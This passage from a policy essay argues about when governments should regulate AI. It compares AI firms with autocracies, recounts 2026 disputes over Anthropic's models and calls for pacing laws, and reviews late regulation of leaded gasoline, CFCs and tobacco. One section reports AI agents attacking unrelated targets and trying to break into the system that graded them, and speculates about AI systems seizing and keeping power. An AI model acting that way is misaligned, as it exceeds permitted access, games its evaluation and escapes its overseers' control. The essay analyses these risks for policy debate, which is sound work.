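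A less burdensome rule changes the result more. If the rule imposed a burden of only 2 and still had an even chance of missing its target, it would be worth adopting if the risk were above about 7%, even if a late response imposed a burden of 60. This supports starting with measures such as incident reports and counts of large chip clusters, which also give governments some of the information they lack.

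Parson recommends controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. He admits that this would move some authority from elected legislators to experts and raise questions about who holds the experts to account. If Pierson is right, these controls may also be hard to adjust in practice, because companies and agencies will invest in whatever rules come first. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider a rule, but companies might then put off complying in the hope that it would lapse.

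The case for waiting is strongest where a late rule would still work. A government can pass a rule on hiring software late and still apply it to every employer, though some applicants will have suffered in the meantime. But if it delays safeguards against the release of a dangerous model, the model may be released first, leaving the government able only to respond to the harm.

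## How far the comparison with autocracies holds

Governments could find AI harder to limit later because of switching costs, better algorithms or untraceable copies of models, even if nobody behaves like a dictator. The comparison with autocracies adds the claim that people who hold power won't accept limits once they feel secure. Several authors have published parts of that argument, but none appears to have set it out in full.

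*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that totalitarian regimes have often fallen at vulnerable moments such as a dictator's death. AI systems would be hard to "kill", so they could give a regime a continuity that no human ruler can. This argument covers governments that use AI but not AI companies. *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, by the former European Commission official Paul Nemitz and others, warns of "AI Dictatorship" in its subtitle. According to Tech Policy Press, the book blames three decades of weak regulation for today's concentrations of wealth and power. An essay published by Common Dreams attacks a proposed moratorium on AI regulation and opens with its author's memories of a childhood under Enver Hoxha, the communist dictator of Albania.

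The argument these writers suggest has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People or groups with entrenched power seldom surrender it.
2. AI's developers, or AI systems themselves, are becoming entrenched in the same way.
3. Governments must therefore set limits before that happens.

### Surrendering power and losing it

The record supports the claim that autocracies rarely give up power voluntarily, but the argument about regulating AI needs more than that. By the rough estimate given earlier, about one autocratic regime in 200 deliberately democratizes in a given year, while about one in 20 ends. The second figure is more relevant to AI, because a regulator that can compel a company doesn't need it to volunteer.

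The argument also assumes that power-holders become harder to remove over time. The evidence for this is limited even among autocracies, because much of the apparent strengthening could come from weak regimes falling early.

Companies also usually have much less to lose from regulation than dictators have from giving up power. A dictator who allows a free election may lose his office, his fortune and his freedom, whereas a company that accepts an audit keeps its business and its directors have no reason to fear exile. We should therefore expect companies to concede more readily than dictators, at least over minor rules. We should not expect the same readiness from a company facing a ban on training its next model if investors have already paid for that model.

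### The withdrawal of June 2026

An autocrat commands the army and the police. An AI company commands neither, and the US government demonstrated the difference in June 2026.

The dispute began with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models and explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. On June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. On June 12, the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models.

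The department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards for general use, wherever they lived. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. It objected that the government had found only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

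Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 days. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that the company offered to give federal authorities new models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. It had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and open conflict with the government could have jeopardized the sale.

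On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, also describes it as involuntary licensing in practice.

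These events are hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading AI companies already have an autocrat's security. No official could have ended Pinochet's government by sending a letter. But this was an easy test for the state, because both models were new, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could turn to competitors. An order to shut down every advanced model would have disrupted many more businesses, as well as public agencies, so the government's success in June is weak evidence that it could issue such an order in five years.

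If the worry is about unaccountable power, a president who decides in private which models the public may use resembles an autocrat more than a company that obeys him does. The administration has still not published its framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress warns that, because the rules are secret, a president could give one party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, but with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic also asked for a transparent process set out in law.

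### Governments that need their companies

A government that can coerce a company may not want to. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump as completely committed to AI and a federal consensus on regulation as almost unimaginable that year. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that most governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. They also depend on companies for expertise. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

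The most developed scholarly version of the case for acting early does not draw on autocracies. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between policymakers and a new interest group. Society learns about a technology's harms mainly by using it, so the industry has to grow before anyone knows which rules would be best. But the industry gains political influence as it grows, and by the time policymakers have learned enough, it may be able to block regulation. Callander's account gives a political cause for Collingridge's dilemma.

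An invented example shows that regulating as early as possible isn't always best. Suppose a government's chance of knowing the right rule rises steadily from 20% in the first year to 100% in the fifth, while its chance of being able to pass that rule falls from 90% to 75%, 55%, 35% and then 15%. If the two are independent, its chance of ending up with the right rule rises from 18% in the first year to a peak of 33% in the third, then falls to 15% in the fifth, so it should act in the third year. If it could hold its chance of passing a rule at 75%, it would do best to wait until the fifth.

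Protecting a government's ability to act may therefore matter more than acting quickly. Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency, which is harder for lobbyists to influence than a legislature. Another suggestion is to shape the industry so that the richest companies aren't also the ones that employ the most people and have the most public sympathy.

Callander's account also gives some reason to doubt that AI companies are politically entrenched. In that account, an industry's influence depends on the votes it can deliver, which depend on how many people work for it and its suppliers, where they live, how the public feels about it, and how much it can spend. AI companies have plenty of money, but they employ few people for their size, and Americans have grown more worried about their products. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers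 and White House officials regard the industry's leaders as a serious political liability. Money can still buy a lot of influence, however. Callander points out that the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

At least one company, the East India Company, has ruled territory. According to Chesterman, it controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain transferred the Company's territories, troops and administration to the Crown. So a state subdued a company far more powerful, in the ordinary sense, than any AI developer. But it acted only after a rebellion that had begun among the Company's own soldiers, and Indians exchanged one unelected ruler for another, as people usually do when an autocratic regime falls.

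Between 2020 and 2023, China's government disciplined its technology companies, wiping trillions of dollars off their share values, and Alibaba split into six units. Chesterman thinks the US and the EU might balk at such costs. Kaire notes that Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees AI and has promoted firms that share his priorities. People who owe their success in AI to Xi could become a new base of support for him, making him less dependent on established party elites. AI companies in China therefore look more like members of the ruler's coalition than his rivals.

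### AI systems as the holders of power

Some people worry less about AI companies than about the systems they build. In a November 2026 memo, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) bases part of his concern on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the system that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of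 hijacked computers.

The incident is evidence that AI agents can seize resources without permission, but much weaker evidence that they can keep those resources against determined opposition, as entrenchment would require. The agents involved also had no office, territory or supporters to defend.

If AI systems did become entrenched, they would probably be harder to remove than the failure rates of past autocracies suggest. Dictators age and die, their allies turn on them, and their soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Copies of an AI model don't age, and they might not turn on one another. A government can also offer a ruler immunity or safe exile in return for giving up control, but it isn't clear what it could offer an AI system.

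The history of autocracies can illustrate the worry that AI systems would want to keep power, but it is not evidence of whether they would. Autocrats cling to office partly because they fear what their successors will do to them and partly because they enjoy the rewards of power. An AI system's goals depend on how its developers train it, and only research on AI can show what those goals are.

### Companies that ask for limits

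Unlike entrenched rulers, who rarely ask anyone to restrain them, AI companies have repeatedly asked for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On September 12, Amodei published a plan to slow improvements in AI's capabilities, and within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

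Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen report that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. The same day, Altman and Brockman asked for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

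These requests partly resemble the concessions that ruling parties made from strength. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, and that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Anthropic could expect to do well under such rules, as Taiwan's KMT expected to do well in fair elections. Amodei also rules out the concession that would hurt Anthropic most, calling a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Barnett finds this unsurprising because AI companies tend to choose leaders who believe in the benefits of building advanced AI, and those leaders stand to gain enormously if development continues.

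But the parallel is incomplete. The ruling parties that Slater and Wong studied conceded after a setback showed that their power had peaked, while Anthropic's business is still growing. The KMT also had no competitor in Taiwan that could take over the government as soon as the party loosened its control, whereas an AI company that slows down alone may lose its customers.

Suppose two companies each gain 2 if both race and 3 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 2. A law that slows both would give each 3. A company in this position might sincerely want regulation and still refuse to slow down without it. Amodei makes the same point when he says only a legal mandate can ensure every company complies.

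The same reasoning suggests that voluntary promises won't last. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell too far behind its models, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organizers cited the dropped commitments, according to The Next Web. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the promise, so it faced the same commitment problem as the frightened elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

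Karpf makes a related criticism of Amodei's evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the law requires it. Anthropic is inviting its evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave. Karpf also expects many of them to apply for better-paid jobs at the company they are evaluating.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

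Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, fears rules that are too heavy. He says Amodei's plan is an obvious case of this capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Karpf, who fears rules that are too weak, thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares Karpf's suspicion of the companies but also calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation.

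Callander's account partly supports the charge. It predicts that the first companies in a market will use their influence to get standards that favor their own technology, and that later entrants will copy that technology to avoid being shut out. Sacks's objection is weaker if the law covers only the most advanced models, as Amodei intends, because most small developers would then be exempt. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

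Companies' actions are better evidence of their motives than their requests, but that evidence is mixed. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which slowed its own work without binding anyone else. Brockman signed OpenAI's memo in favor of limits, but he also backs Leading the Future, which spends money to oppose strict AI rules. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recalls that companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and describes their promises as fickle.

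So far the requests have produced little. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but by early December no new federal laws had followed. Because AI was advancing so quickly, the signatories of a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked developers to negotiate their own pacing agreement, with independent checks, though they wrote that this would not replace government action. Still, it would be strange to ask a ruler to draft the limits on his own power, and the request suggests that the signatories had little confidence that legislation would arrive in time.

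### Industries that governments regulated late

Even if AI companies are becoming entrenched, governments need to act early only if later limits would fail. Industries that sold harmful products for decades are a closer comparison than dictatorships, since a government can regulate a company without overthrowing it. Leaded gasoline, ozone-damaging chemicals, and tobacco had all become part of daily life before governments restricted them effectively.

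Oil companies began selling gasoline with a lead additive in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The manufacturers suspended sales while the US surgeon general investigated, but a committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, industry-paid scientists did much of the research on the additive's safety.

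The change came from another industry. Car makers began fitting catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits in the 1970s, and they needed lead-free fuel because lead ruins the converters. Researchers then found that the lead in people's blood had fallen as lead in gasoline fell, and regulators cut the amount allowed in gasoline by about 90% from the start of 1986. Refiners could prevent engine knock in other ways, including with ethanol, which engineers had known about in the 1920s.

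**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Companies began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence and around 1980 stopped most of its work on substitutes because regulation looked unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont supported international limits the next year, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. Later amendments ended nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. Many uses still had no good substitute on sale in 1987, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

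Studies in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs but also barred states from requiring a stronger one. It banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Resistance to regulation weakened much more in the 1990s, when leaked documents revealed what companies had known about the risks, states sued to recover medical costs, and evidence about secondhand smoke gave nonsmokers a reason to demand restrictions. The companies accepted limits on marketing in a settlement with 46 states in 1998, and Congress gave a federal agency power to regulate tobacco products in 2009. Smokers had few satisfying substitutes, though they could quit. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022.

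| Product | Serious evidence of harm | Effective limits | Years between them | What broke the resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline (United States) | 1924 | 1986 | 62 | Car makers needed lead-free fuel; blood tests |
| CFCs (rich countries) | 1974 | 1987 treaty, 1996 phase-out | 13 to 22 | Ozone loss over Antarctica; the largest producer changed sides |
| Tobacco (United States) | 1950 | 1998 settlement, 2009 law | 48 to 59 | Lawsuits, leaked documents and nonsmokers' demands |

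The dates involve judgment. For example, the delay for tobacco shrinks to 21 years if the advertising ban counts as an effective limit. On any reasonable dating, governments did limit all three products after people had come to rely on them, but they took a long time to do it, and tobacco killed millions of people in the meantime.

The history of leaded gasoline fits poorly with the idea of a regulation window. The industry defeated the first attempt to stop it when it was only about three years old, and lost half a century later, when leaded fuel was nearly everywhere. The regulators' allies mattered more than the product's age. Insurers and banks that had to pay for AI-assisted cyberattacks might side with AI regulators, as car makers sided with the regulators of leaded fuel, though nobody can count on it.

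Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 tobacco law, and rivals complained that its limits on advertising would protect the company's lead. They may have been right, but the law still gave regulators new powers. A rule can be effective even if a company wants it for selfish reasons, so legislators need to judge what the rule would do.

These cases have the same weakness as Treisman's list of democratizations, because all of them ended in success. Fossil fuels are a less encouraging example. Scientists have warned governments about carbon dioxide since the 1960s, but global emissions from burning coal, oil and gas have kept rising. Small aircraft in the United States still burn leaded fuel, partly because replacements have been slow to reach them.

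Advanced AI would differ from all three products in ways that mostly make late limits riskier. The lead in children's blood fell soon after governments restricted leaded gasoline, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But stopping production of a dangerous model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded, which is why Barnett rates releasing one as almost impossible to reverse. The pace also differs, since the quickest of the three responses took 13 years and Amodei is worried about the next six to 12 months.

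Substitutes are also harder to find for advanced AI than for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but a company that wants an AI system to do its research can't get the same result from a much weaker one. Older models and specialized tools could meet some of the demand, as they would under Barnett's plan. Countries could also give up CFCs without fearing for their security, whereas Amodei opposes an AI pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. An effective limit might therefore need the agreement of governments that distrust one another.

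AI may be easier to limit in two respects. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, much as a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The AI companies' leaders are also asking for binding rules before a catastrophe, whereas DuPont waited 12 years after the first warning and the tobacco companies fought such rules for decades.
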